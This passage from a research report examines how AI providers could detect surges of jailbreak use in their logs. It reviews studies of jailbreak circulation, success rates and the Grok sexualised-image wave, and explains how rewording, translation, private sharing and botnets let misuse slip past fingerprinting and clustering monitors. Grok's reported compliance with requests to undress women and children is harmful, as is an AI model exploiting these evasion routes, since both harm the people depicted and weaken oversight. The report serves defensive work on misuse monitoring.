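Most of the variant's false events were spam, and most of that spam did not appear in MABED's list. This is probably because MABED uses mentions, which are evidence that real people are paying attention. A program can post the same advertisement a thousand times, but it can't easily make people reply to it or pass it on.

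Mentions also helped with timing. MABED dated the start of the Fort Hood event to the half-hour in which the shooting happened, while the variant placed it two days later, when media coverage peaked. MABED had the whole month of tweets to work with, so this result doesn't show that it could have given a warning within half an hour. Guille and Favre later ran it live for almost a year on tweets about the French president, updating the results every ten minutes, but they give no accuracy figures for that period.

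The test is small, with gaps of only six events for English and four for French. If the lists were independent samples, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven for English and more than one time in four for French. They aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. Both gaps point the same way, and the finding about spam could plausibly explain them. But Li and colleagues warn that studies in this field use different datasets, many of them unavailable to others, which makes it hard to say which method is best. The result also comes from Twitter in 2009 and 2012, and spammers can add @ signs to their tweets too.

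The bigger difficulty for a provider is how the annotators decided which detected events were correct. If 500 people had pasted the same jailbreak in one afternoon, the annotators would probably have marked it as a false event, because no newspaper would have covered it. A coordinated campaign also looks much more like the spam that MABED filtered out than like the news it kept. A substitute for mentions could therefore help a provider recognise a viral jailbreak, but the provider should still keep the bursts that the substitute would filter out.

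### Bursts in search queries

Search engine logs are a closer precedent for AI usage logs than Twitter is, because they are private, each entry is a request to a machine, and they contain no mentions.

Vlachos and colleagues (2004), in *Identifying similarities, periodicities and bursts for online search queries*, worked on the logs of Microsoft's MSN search engine. They counted how often people made each query on each day and smoothed the counts with a moving average, MA. Day i belongs to a burst if

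MA(i) > mean(MA) + x · sd(MA)

where sd is the standard deviation and x is usually between 1.5 and 2. A 7-day average brings out short bursts and a 30-day average brings out long ones. They could then look up which other queries had surged at about the same time, which is a way of finding related queries that share no words.

The method needs only a count for each day, but the threshold is low. If the smoothed counts followed a bell curve, an x of 1.5 would mark about 24 days a year as bursts even if nothing had happened. That may be fine for a researcher exploring old logs, but it would produce far too many alarms for a safety team tracking a million phrases.

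In *Investigating query bursts in a web search engine*, Subašić and Castillo (2013) applied a much stricter test to a year of US Yahoo searches. They divided a query's share of the day's searches by its share of all searches up to that day. A burst was a period in which this ratio was at least 3.5 times its average for the year. They kept only queries with a single burst of three days or more, which left 190. One example is "snl sarah palin", which became 22 times as frequent within two days when Palin appeared on *Saturday Night Live*. The three-day minimum gives very clear bursts, but it would exclude a jailbreak whose burst lasted only one afternoon.

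They then asked whether a burst came from more people or from the same people searching more often. They concluded that it was mostly more people, because the number of distinct users divided by the number of searches did not change significantly. That ratio can't exceed 1, yet the printed averages are 1.47 before the burst and 1.65 during it, so these figures are probably searches per user. If so, each person searched slightly more often, but new people still account for most of the rise.

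The searchers also behaved differently during a burst. Sessions that included the query averaged 3.2 queries, up from 2.7, and 3.7 clicks on results, up from 2.3. An assistant's log similarly records what users do after pasting a prompt, such as asking a follow-up question or correcting the model. This might be the closest thing to a mention in a log, because it suggests that somebody read the reply. But a script that runs a language model can also write follow-up questions.

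Google Trends uses Google's private search logs to show the public how interest in a search term changes over time. It removes repeated searches by the same person within a short period, along with searches made by Google's own AI features. An AI provider would need a similar rule for its agents, since one user's request can set off hundreds of automated prompts. Google also filters out most other automated searches but leaves a few in, because removing them would show the people responsible that Google had identified them. A provider that published trends from its usage logs would face the same choice.

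### Counting accounts instead of prompts

The simplest substitute for mentions is the number of distinct accounts that use a phrase. Some evidence from Twitter supports this. In *Streaming First Story Detection with application to Twitter*, Petrović, Osborne and Lavrenko (2010) grouped 160 million tweets into threads on the same subject and looked for the fastest-growing ones. They found that the number of users who write about an event indicates its importance better than the number of tweets does. Guille and Favre suggest adding distinct users and their locations to MABED as features.

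Malicious searches can produce many requests from few IP addresses. In *Searching the Searchers with SearchAudit*, John, Yu and colleagues took 500 queries from a hacker website, most of them for finding websites with security flaws, and looked for them in a month of sampled logs from Microsoft's search engine, now called Bing. They found 122 of the queries in 122,529 requests from only 174 IP addresses, or about 700 requests per address.

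The jailbreaks in WildChat show the same pattern, but less strongly. Based on Zhao and colleagues' figures, the most-used prompt averaged 18 uses per user, compared with about four for "Do Anything Now".

MABED's formulas would need little change to count accounts. M(t, i) would become the number of accounts that used the phrase in slice i, and N(i) the number of accounts active in that slice. A script on one account could then add only one to each slice, but with half-hour slices it could still add 48 a day. It would be better to count an account only the first time it uses the phrase, so that the detector measures how fast the phrase reaches new people.

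The number of accounts can differ from the number of people using them. One operator can open a hundred accounts and use each one lightly, and *SBotMiner* (2010) reports that such slow, distributed search bots are difficult to identify. Conversely, a company may send the requests of thousands of its own users through one account, so a jailbreak that spread among those users would look like heavy use by a single customer. IP addresses don't reliably identify users either, since they can change in the middle of a conversation. Zhao and colleagues found that request headers, which include the browser version and preferred languages, rarely change because they are usually tied to the device. However, many devices send identical headers, so a header can't always distinguish one user from another.

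The number of accounts also doesn't show how dangerous a jailbreak is. "Do Anything Now" had the most users of the seven jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues counted, but only 16% of its uses produced a reply that either of their two classifiers flagged as toxic. The figure was between 60% and 70% for four of the others, and 71% for the one with the fewest users. A provider that ranked these jailbreaks by accounts alone would put the least effective one first, so it would also need to check the model's replies.

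### Account age, payment and country

If most of the accounts in a burst are a day old, somebody may have created them to produce it. John and colleagues used a similar signal, whether a search came with a new cookie (a small file that a site stores in a browser to recognise it later). Nearly all the malicious searches they started from had a new cookie, because automated tools either block cookies or send invalid ones. Few ordinary searches had one. The signal was strong enough that they used it to choose which of their automatically generated search patterns to trust.

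New accounts are weaker evidence of coordinated misuse for an AI assistant, because a famous jailbreak may also attract curious people who have never used the assistant before. John and colleagues note that attackers might also avoid looking new by obtaining old cookies, possibly by hijacking ordinary users' accounts. A detector could then rely on other signs of a normal user, such as a long history, a real browser and clicks on results.

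Each extra paid account costs money, so a burst across 300 paid accounts with different cards is expensive to fake. A card that appears on 40 accounts strongly suggests that one customer controls them. But people who only want to try a jailbreak they saw online may well use a free account, so a detector that counted only paying users could miss most of a viral spread. Stolen cards would also make one operator look like many customers.

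Use of a prompt in many countries suggests that people found it independently, since a group of friends or a classroom would normally be in one place. The provider has to compare this spread with that of its usual traffic. Google Trends divides each count by all searches from the same place and period, because otherwise the places with the most searches would always rank highest.

Attackers can also produce this geographic spread, often without trying, because many use botnets, networks of hijacked computers with addresses around the world. The searches that John and colleagues flagged came from more than 42,000 addresses, almost half of them in large countries such as the United States, Russia and China. Those three countries account for 47% of the addresses in WildChat. The services and years differ, but a detector that used only countries could easily mistake a botnet for an ordinary crowd.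 Conversely, a viral jailbreak written in Turkish and shared on a Turkish forum might come almost entirely from one country.

### Shared links and public posts

Some assistants let users share a conversation by link. A shared link is the closest thing in the log to a mention, because one person has chosen to show something to another. If 200 people open a link to a conversation that contains a template, and 50 of them then paste the template, the provider can trace its path from person to person.

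No provider appears to have published how often jailbreaks spread through shared conversation links. Someone passing on a jailbreak can copy the text into a forum or group chat, which leaves nothing in the log, and has an obvious reason not to store it on the provider's own site. A lack of shared links is therefore no evidence against viral spread. Most shared conversations are presumably harmless, so a large number of links may only mean that people are sharing a funny story.

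The provider can also search public forums for a bursting phrase. A matching post can explain how strangers came to send the same text, and its date and readership help explain the timing and size of the burst. A match doesn't prove that the users are independent, since one operator can copy a public jailbreak into a hundred accounts. It also doesn't prove harm, because people share templates for translation and homework too.

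A missing match is even harder to interpret. In a comparable check, Subašić and Castillo looked for their 190 bursts in the log of Yahoo's separate news search. Many of the 190 were about subjects that traditional media would not treat as news, such as "fallout 3 walkthrough", a request for help with a video game. In the news log, 59 hardly appeared. Another 37 appeared but peaked more than ten days apart in the two logs. Only 94, or about half, had matching bursts, so a real surge can easily be absent from a second source.

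Public posts may be more useful as a starting point than as confirmation. John and colleagues took the 122 queries they had found and collected every other search made from the same addresses that day. They turned the results into patterns that allow for small changes in wording, then repeated the process with the new queries. In three months of logs, they found about 4 million more malicious queries this way. The method starts from known examples and doesn't require any rise in frequency, so it isn't burst detection, but a provider could do the same with jailbreaks from public forums and then watch the resulting patterns for bursts.

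Using only the 100 queries that the hacker site had posted before 2009, they also recovered all 22 that it posted during 2009. Some of these appeared in the search logs several months before the site posted them. A provider that waited for a public post before acting on a burst would have been months late on those queries.

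## Does a spreading jailbreak produce a short, sharp surge?

A burst detector works best when a count jumps within hours, as it often does when news breaks on Twitter. Jailbreaks seem to spread more slowly. In 2023, the year with the best evidence, versions of the same template circulated for months, and some groups kept their templates off public sites. But the wave of image requests to Grok in January 2026 shows that misuse of an AI assistant can multiply within days, at least when it happens in public.

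### How jailbreaks circulated in 2023

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from Reddit, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They included 1,405 jailbreaks, an average of fewer than four a day.

Many of the jailbreaks were versions of each other. Shen and colleagues grouped them by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one prompt into another, linking pairs that were similar enough, and looking for tightly connected groups. They found 131 families, about nine in ten of which had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days.

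These figures count posts, while a provider's log records uses. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 (78.7%) did so only once, but a single post on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, which had 2.3 million members, could lead thousands of people to try the same text that evening. A family that lasted 208 days could therefore have caused several bursts in the logs, each a few hours long.

Other findings are clearer evidence of slow spread. Jailbreaks reached the websites an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. The original "Do Anything Now" family appeared on one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and its variants began to appear elsewhere about a month later. A family that Shen and colleagues call "Anarchy" took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. This delay may have been intentional, because people on Discord asked others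 not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Even a very effective jailbreak could stay in circulation for a long time. Five of the prompts succeeded at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days.

How fast a jailbreak spreads affects which detectors can work. Suppose that use of a template grows steadily from 20 a day to 400 a day over 23 days, which is about 14% a day. With a fixed baseline of 20, an alarm set three standard deviations above it would go off at 34 uses a day, probably within the first five days. But EARS C1, which takes its baseline from the previous seven counts, would probably miss the whole twentyfold rise. Each day's count would be about 1.6 times the average of the previous seven, but because those seven counts were also rising, their standard deviation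 would be large enough to put the alarm level at about 1.8 times the average.

The sample may also make jailbreaks look more public than they are. Shen and colleagues found their Discord servers through a public directory and chose from those with the most members, so they would have missed small private groups. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *JailbreakHunter* that malicious users often don't share jailbreaks that work, and that forums become a poorer source as discussion gets more secretive. They give no figures for how common this is, but the requests for secrecy on Discord support their claim.

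A provider can also shorten a jailbreak's lifespan by updating its model. Shen and colleagues tested prompts from the 11 main families on three versions of GPT-3.5. The prompts succeeded 69% of the time on the March 2023 version and 67% on the June version, but only 10% on the November version. The "Do Anything Now" family had stopped spreading by then, and the researchers think OpenAI's continued patching may be the reason.

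### A dataset with bursts built in

Piet and colleagues built the JailbreaksOverTime dataset because they could not use a provider's logs. It contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, all dated between February and December 2023. The harmless prompts are from WildChat, and about 900 of the jailbreaks are from Shen and colleagues' collection. The other 3,000 are from a simulation based on votes at JailbreakChat, so the dataset may be less suitable for testing a burst detector than it first appears.

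Piet and colleagues recovered the votes for 76 templates from 188 archived copies of the site, then drew ten jailbreaks at random for each day. They assumed that novices choose well-known jailbreaks, while experienced users choose whatever is gaining votes fastest, and gave each type of user an equal chance of making a draw. If v is a template's net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and g is the rate at which v is growing, the probability of drawing template i is

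P(i) = ½ · v(i) / Σv + ½ · g(i) / Σg

where the sums cover all the templates on the site that day, and any negative v or g counts as zero.

Before drawing, they found the day on which each template received the most net votes, discarded its earlier votes, and treated that day as its first appearance. The table shows the effect on an invented template. The other templates' combined net votes stay at 1,800, because some gain a total of 80 votes a day and others lose a total of 80.

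| Day | Net votes | Gained that day | Expected draws out of ten, all votes kept | Expected draws out of ten, votes before the peak discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 80 | 50 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 200 | 120 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 260 | 60 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 290 | 30 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 300 | 10 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The template becomes popular over four days when all the votes are kept, but jumps from nothing to about a third of the day's jailbreaks when the early votes are discarded. Every template in the simulation starts at its peak like this, so a burst detector would get credit for finding jumps that Piet and colleagues' rule had created. The rule did less harm to their own work because they were testing classifiers that judge one prompt at a time.

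The simulation also hides some bursts. For days with no archived copy of the site, Piet and colleagues estimated the votes by drawing a straight line between the copies before and after, which flattens any spike shorter than the gap. They also sampled exactly ten jailbreaks every day, so the total can't surge, though one template can take a larger share of the ten.

Piet and colleagues also used this dataset to measure drift. The miss rate of a classifier they left unchanged rose to only 5.5%, which suggests that the wording of jailbreaks changed slowly. They found that a classifier retrained every week on its own labels could keep up, which they also attribute to slow drift.

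However, Shen and colleagues report that JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023. If so, the simulated jailbreaks from the second half of the year all use templates that were already months old, and real jailbreaks may have changed faster. Piet and colleagues write that the 76 templates first appeared at various points throughout 2023, but that may only mean their votes peaked at different times.

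Use of a jailbreak can also surge while drift is slow. If 10,000 people pasted a year-old template tomorrow, the template's count would burst, but a classifier trained on that template would recognise the copies, so its miss rate would not rise.

### What public chat logs can show

Public chat logs record jailbreaks being used rather than posted, so they should be a better place to look for bursts. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), one of the largest, contains a million conversations that people had with 25 models on a free website between April and August 2023. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 5% of them as potentially harmful.

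Zheng and colleagues counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the tool flagged anything the user wrote. By this measure, attempts made up 3.2% of conversations with the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, an open model, and 22.8% of conversations with the 33-billion-parameter version. The difference could come from a template or script that was popular for a few days, or from a small group of persistent users. The published records don't include the time of each conversation, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

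Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian analysed 2.2 million conversations from six datasets in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025). WildChat, which includes timestamps, was the only dataset they could use to study change over a long period. They found that the toxicity of users' messages stayed roughly the same from month to month, while the toxicity of the model's replies fell in June 2023 and mostly stayed lower. They attribute the fall to a model update.

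This finding doesn't rule out bursts, because a short one would barely change a monthly figure. WildChat has about 200,000 user messages a month, and Zhao and colleagues' two classifiers flagged around a tenth of them as toxic. Two hundred people pasting a jailbreak in one afternoon would have raised that month's count of toxic messages by only about 1%. Creo and colleagues also define a jailbreak as any conversation with a harmful result, whether or not the user pasted a template, so a rise in one template could go unnoticed among ordinary rude or sexual messages.

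The drop in June 2023 suggests that a provider detecting bursts by counting safety flags on replies would need a new baseline after every model update, because the count can change sharply while users behave as before.

Nobody appears to have published daily counts for the seven jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues identified in WildChat, although the data would allow it. Anyone counting them would have to account for changes in the service. Zhao and colleagues ran one chatbot on GPT-3.5 and another on GPT-4, and they suspended the second from July to October 2023. When it came back, many phrases would have become more common at once. The later release also has spikes from automated templates, and Hicke and Tomlinson left out every WildChat conversation from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of them.

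### The Grok image wave

Grok has a public account on X, and users can mention it in a reply to ask it to alter a photo. On 31 December 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI owns X and makes Grok, posted a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini. Over the following days, users flooded the account with requests to undress people in photos, including women and children.

The best public counts of the wave come from a New York Times article, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), which used data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, so the daily average rose about fourteenfold. Output peaked at nearly 600,000 images a day, according to a caption in a reprint of the article,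 *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*.

The widely quoted figure of 3 million sexualised images comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 of the images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised. CCDH then applied that share to an estimated total of 4.6 million images.

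With a sample this large, sampling error would probably change the result by only about 30,000 images in either direction. The definition matters much more. CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, which would include Musk's picture of himself. Conger and colleagues counted only images of women, using two AI models and some manual checks, and their deliberately cautious estimate was 1.8 million. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) gives a third count, by deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. She analysed 24 hours of Grok's posts in early January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour.

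| What the estimate covers | Period | Total | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images, Conger and colleagues | Nine days before Musk's posts | 311,762 | 35,000 |
| All images, Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | More than 4.4 million | 489,000 |
| Sexualised images of women, Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | At least 1.8 million | 200,000 |
| Sexualised images of anyone, CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 3.0 million | 273,000 |
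| Sexually suggestive or nudifying images, Oh | 24 hours in early January | 161,000 | 161,000 |

Any of the detectors described earlier would have caught a rise this large, but it lasted longer than a typical spike. The nine-day average was about 80% of the peak, so Grok must have been posting images at close to the peak rate for most of that time. The number fell only after X restricted image creation on its platform to paying users on 8 January. EARS C1 would have stopped raising alarms by about then even without the restriction, because its seven-day baseline would have contained only days from the surge.

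In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images from the week around Musk's post and found that 8,500 different users had requested them, an average of about 2.4 each. But when the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR) analysed about 1,600 requests from a single hour on 7 January for *Grok'd*, it found that a few prolific accounts had made a substantial share of them.

More than half of the requests in that hour had similar or repeated wording, including dozens of near-identical prompts that people seemed to have copied and pasted. CIR found the requests by keyword search, which would make the wording look more uniform than it was. Even so, a detector that counted words such as "bikini" would probably have found the wave.

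The wave is weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because most of these users don't seem to have needed one. They made short, plain requests and Grok complied. Every image was a public reply, so other users could see what to ask for and that the request would work. Bouchaud found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies, nearly all to somebody else's post. Other people see a jailbreak in a private chat only if the user shares it, so it would probably spread more slowly.

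The fall in January may also be smaller than it looks. X's restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could keep making sexual images in private. Tweet Binder collects only posts on X, so its counts would not include users who moved to the app or website.

Some users looked for ways around the new limits. On 9 January, CIR's analysts took 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to create illegal images of children. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technology behind such images, cites a 404 Media article from that month headlined "Inside the Telegram Channel Jailbreaking Grok Over and Over Again". These workarounds are closer to jailbreaks than the original requests were, but there seem to be no public figures for how often people used them or how quickly they spread.

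### How misuse has circulated since 2025

No one appears to have repeated Shen and colleagues' timing study on jailbreaks from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent evidence is from 4chan, an anonymous forum where people make and trade sexual images of real people without their consent. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) analysed 282,154 posts and found that 12% mentioned a tool or other resource for this purpose. The paper cites Grok's 12.9% share of the mentions of specific models as a sign that jailbroken general-purpose models play a significant part.

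Mentions of these resources spiked briefly in July and August 2025. The study links the spike to a decision by Civitai, a website for sharing image models, to remove models of real people in May. The spike came about two months later, so it may have other causes. But if the link is real, a provider could see a burst because people lost access to another service, even if nobody had found a new jailbreak.

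Many people on the forum ask someone else to make the image. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) identified 16,876 such requests, about a fifth of the posts it examined, and matched 3,814 of them to a response. If the person responding used a commercial assistant, its provider would see one busy account but not the people who had asked. Others use image models such as Stable Diffusion, which can run on a person's own computer and leave nothing in any provider's log.

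Shen and colleagues had already seen a similar change with text. From September 2023, websites supplied more than 75% of the new jailbreaks in their collection, up from a minority. They think this is because people had begun to release a jailbreak and a model together as a service. Users of such a service don't need to copy the jailbreak, and all their requests may reach the provider through one account.

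### Which jailbreaks should burst

A burst is most likely when a jailbreak works immediately, needs no skill beyond pasting, and reaches a large audience at once. Musk's post reached an audience that large, and a popular post on a large Reddit forum might too. The release of a new model could also cause bursts. Shen and colleagues found that jailbreaks were longest in June, September and November 2023, the months when OpenAI released more capable versions of ChatGPT with stronger safeguards. This suggests people were rewriting their prompts in response, and many might have tested the new versions in the same few days.

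A jailbreak that passes between small private groups probably won't cause a burst in usage. Each new group adds a few users, and weeks may pass before the next group gets the jailbreak. The best documented example is the "Anarchy" family before it reached public sites.

A well-known jailbreak can also be used too steadily to produce a burst. "Do Anything Now" appears in WildChat at an average rate of about six uses in every 2,700 conversations, which would be about 22,000 uses a day on a service with 10 million daily conversations. The rate on a commercial service is probably much lower, since Jin and colleagues note that people attempt more jailbreaks on anonymous public platforms. But even 200 uses a day would become part of the baseline if they arrived evenly. A provider could find these copies more easily by searching for the known text than by looking for bursts.

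Jailbreaks that don't burst can be as effective as those that do. Shen and colleagues tested 129 prompts from outside the main families on GPT-3.5, and 16 of them, half from Discord, succeeded more than 95% of the time. The November 2023 version blocked most of the popular prompts, but three from these smaller families, two of them from Discord, still worked more than 80% of the time.

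## What should be counted when users reword a prompt?

A jailbreak can spread quickly without showing up as a burst if the provider counts something that differs between copies, such as exact wording. Some people translate a template or have a language model rewrite it, and their versions may not share a single phrase.

### Words and phrases

Single words are the easiest feature to count, and jailbreaks have a distinctive vocabulary. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, trained classifiers on prompts mostly from Shen and colleagues' collection. One classifier used only how often each word occurred in a prompt, with more weight on rarer words. Given a random jailbreak and a random ordinary prompt, it scored the jailbreak higher 98.7% of the time. BERT, a small language model that takes each word's context into account,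 did so 99.7% of the time.

The count of any one word still might not jump. The classifier combined many words and learned from labelled examples, while a burst detector that counts words one at a time does neither. The most common keyword in the jailbreaks, "ChatGPT", also appears in ordinary prompts.

Phrases are much rarer than words, so their baselines are lower. Piet and colleagues searched 1,638 forum prompts for a few phrases they had noticed recurring in universal jailbreaks. The search returned 318 prompts, 223 of them universal jailbreaks. They then read the other 1,320 by hand and found 715 more, so the search had found less than a quarter of the universal jailbreaks. A burst detector can count every phrase instead of a chosen few, but changing one word still changes every phrase that contains it.

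### Near-duplicate fingerprints

A fingerprint is a short code computed from a text in such a way that similar texts get similar codes. One well-known method is MinHash, which the computer scientist Andrei Broder devised in the 1990s to find near-identical web pages. It cuts each text into overlapping phrases of, say, three words. The similarity of two texts is then

J = (phrases in both texts) / (phrases in either text)

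The prompts "write a short poem about rain" and "write a short poem about snow" contain five different three-word phrases and share three of them, so J is 0.6. MinHash estimates J without comparing the full lists of phrases. It gives each phrase a number using a hash function, a formula whose output looks random but is always the same for the same phrase. It keeps only the smallest number for each prompt, then repeats the process with other hash functions.

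| Phrase | Found in | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 | Hash 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| write a short | both | 7 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| a short poem | both | 3 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| short poem about | both | 9 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| poem about rain | rain prompt | 5 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| poem about snow | snow prompt | 6 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Smallest number, rain prompt | | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Smallest number, snow prompt | | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

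The last two rows are the fingerprints, which agree in three of four places, giving an estimate of 0.75. For each hash function, any of the five phrases is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the fingerprints agree only if that phrase is one of the three that both prompts contain. The chance of agreement is therefore exactly J. With 128 hash functions, the estimate would typically be within about 0.04 of the true value, and the fingerprint would be the same size however long the prompt was.

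This method works better on long templates because the request is a small part of the prompt. If a 300-word template ends with a 15-word request, two copies with unrelated requests share 298 of their 328 distinct three-word phrases, a similarity of 0.91. With a 20-word template, they would share 18 of 48, a similarity of 0.38.

A provider can split each prompt's fingerprint of 128 numbers into 16 bands of eight and count how often each band's value occurs. It can't compare every pair of prompts, since 10 million prompts a day make 50 trillion pairs. Two prompts with a similarity of 0.91 will almost certainly share at least one band, but the chance is less than 1% at a similarity of 0.38. If 200 people paste the 300-word template in an hour, the template's most common value in each band should appear in about 135 of their prompts, against a baseline of practically zero.

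A little rewording defeats the method. Changing every tenth word of the long template reduces its similarity to the original to about 0.5, which leaves only a 6% chance of a shared band. Changing every third word, or translating the template, leaves no three-word phrase intact. If many people copied the same reworded version, it would still have its own fingerprint and could cause its own burst, so the main difficulty is detecting prompts that each user has reworded differently.

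### Extracted templates

Fingerprinting only the template would fix the problem with short templates, because two copies with different payloads would then have the same fingerprint. A language model would first have to separate the template from the payload. Piet and colleagues did this in a system for finding new jailbreaks. To save money, the system extracts a template only if a moderation tool has flagged the model's reply. It then inserts ten other harmful requests into the template, each for a different type of harm, and counts the template as a jailbreak if the replies show at least five types.

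The system missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies, at a false positive rate of 1%. It did worse overall than the team's regularly retrained classifier, but it caught some machine-generated attacks that the classifier missed. Its main benefit for a burst detector is that the provider would be counting templates known to work. It wouldn't help with rewording, since two paraphrases would still be two templates.

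### Refusals and safety flags

A safety flag doesn't depend on exact wording, so the number of flagged replies can rise even if every user rewords the prompt. The number of refusals can rise too, but mostly when a jailbreak fails, because one that works gets an answer.

The drawback is that flags from every kind of misuse go into one total. If classifiers flag 1% of replies on the imagined service, an alarm would require nearly 200 extra flags in an hour, as it would for a word that occurs in 1% of conversations. Classifiers also miss a lot. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also flagged harmless requests for help with CVs, so a busy hiring season might look like a burst of misuse.

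### How Clio groups conversations by meaning

To recognise translations and paraphrases, a detector needs some measure of meaning. Anthropic's Clio, which groups conversations by their summaries, works in five stages.

1. **Facets.** A facet is one attribute of a conversation, such as its language, its number of turns or what the user wanted. Clio computes the simple ones directly. For the others, the model Claude 3 Haiku reads the conversation and answers a question in at most two sentences, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?"

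2. **Embeddings.** A second model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar lists, so each can be treated as a point in space with related answers nearby.

3. **Clusters.** An algorithm called k-means sorts the points into k clusters. It starts with k centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until little changes.

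4. **Names and summaries.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads 50 answers from each cluster and 50 similar ones from just outside it, then writes a name and a short description that distinguish the cluster from its neighbours.

5. **Hierarchy.** Claude proposes broader categories, removes duplicates and assigns each cluster to the best fit. It repeats this until there are few enough categories at the top for an analyst to browse.

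Clio handles translation well because Claude answers in English whatever language the user wrote in, so requests in Turkish and Japanese can end up in the same cluster. In tests on 15 languages, accuracy never fell below 92%.

The question used in the first stage affects whether two versions of a jailbreak end up in the same cluster. If it is about the user's overall request, the answers will mostly describe the payload, so 200 copies of one template with 200 different requests could scatter across dozens of clusters. Tamkin and colleagues give "What is the user's prompting style?" as another possible question, which would be more likely to group the copies.

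The Clio paper estimates that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, including $45 to read and summarise them. At the same prices, processing the imagined assistant's 10 million daily conversations would cost about $4,900 a day. A provider could run Clio on a 1% sample instead, but the sample would include only about two of a wave's 200 jailbreak prompts.

### What the 94% accuracy figure measures

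To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics, such as financial planning. Clio grouped the conversations into small clusters, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 topics. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers think this was partly because Claude was evasive about harmful material, both when writing the conversations and when sorting them, and partly because some of the topics overlapped.

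This is good evidence that Clio can identify what people broadly use an assistant for, but not that it would give a new jailbreak its own cluster. The 20 topics averaged almost 1,000 conversations each. Suppose 30 of the conversations about financial planning had used a new jailbreak and Clio had mixed them in with ordinary questions about pensions. All 30 would have counted as correct, because they were still under financial planning. Even if they had all counted as wrong, accuracy would have fallen by only 0.15 percentage points.

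Tamkin and colleagues also checked real conversations by hand and found that, on average, 3% of those in a cluster didn't belong there. This suggests that existing clusters are mostly accurate, but the check can't detect a cluster that should have formed and didn't. Whether a small group gets its own cluster depends largely on k, the number of clusters, because a run with fewer clusters has to merge more small groups into large ones. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because they could reveal how large a campaign can grow before it is likely to form its own cluster.

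### The same jailbreak counted five ways

Suppose 200 people use the same jailbreak within an hour on the imagined assistant, which handles about 417,000 conversations in that time. They might paste its 300-word template unchanged, or each have a model rewrite it. Their requests might all be on one topic or spread evenly over 40 topics.

The table assumes that an average topic cluster gets 100 conversations an hour, that a cluster for role-play as a prompting style gets 5,000, and that classifiers flag 31% of the replies to the jailbreak. For the two features with almost no baseline, the alarm goes off at 20 uses. The other alarms go off at three standard deviations above the baseline.

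| Feature | Baseline | Alarm level | Pasted, 40 topics | Reworded, one topic | Reworded, 40 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A phrase from the template | About 0 | 20 | **200** | A few at most | A few at most |
| A fingerprint band | About 0 | 20 | **About 135** | A few at most | A few at most |
| A topic cluster | 100 | 130 | 105 | **300** | 105 |
| The role-play cluster | 5,000 | 5,212 | 5,200 | 5,200 | 5,200 |
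| All flagged replies | 4,170 | 4,364 | 4,232 | 4,232 | 4,232 |

Only the counts in bold would set off an alarm. Fingerprints detect a pasted template no matter how much the requests vary. Topic clusters detect a reworded template, but only if people use it to ask for the same thing. If people reword the template and also ask about different topics, none of the five features detects it.

The role-play cluster contains all 200 prompts in every case, but it is too big for them to stand out. If Clio had divided it into 50 clusters of 100 prompts each and put all 200 in one of them, that cluster would have tripled in size.

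A provider could also combine measures of similarity. Jin and colleagues built a tool that compares a prompt with 666 reported jailbreaks by meaning and by shared words. A prompt that is close in meaning to a known jailbreak but shares few of its words may well be a paraphrase. This comparison only works for jailbreaks that somebody has already reported.

### Counting clusters over time

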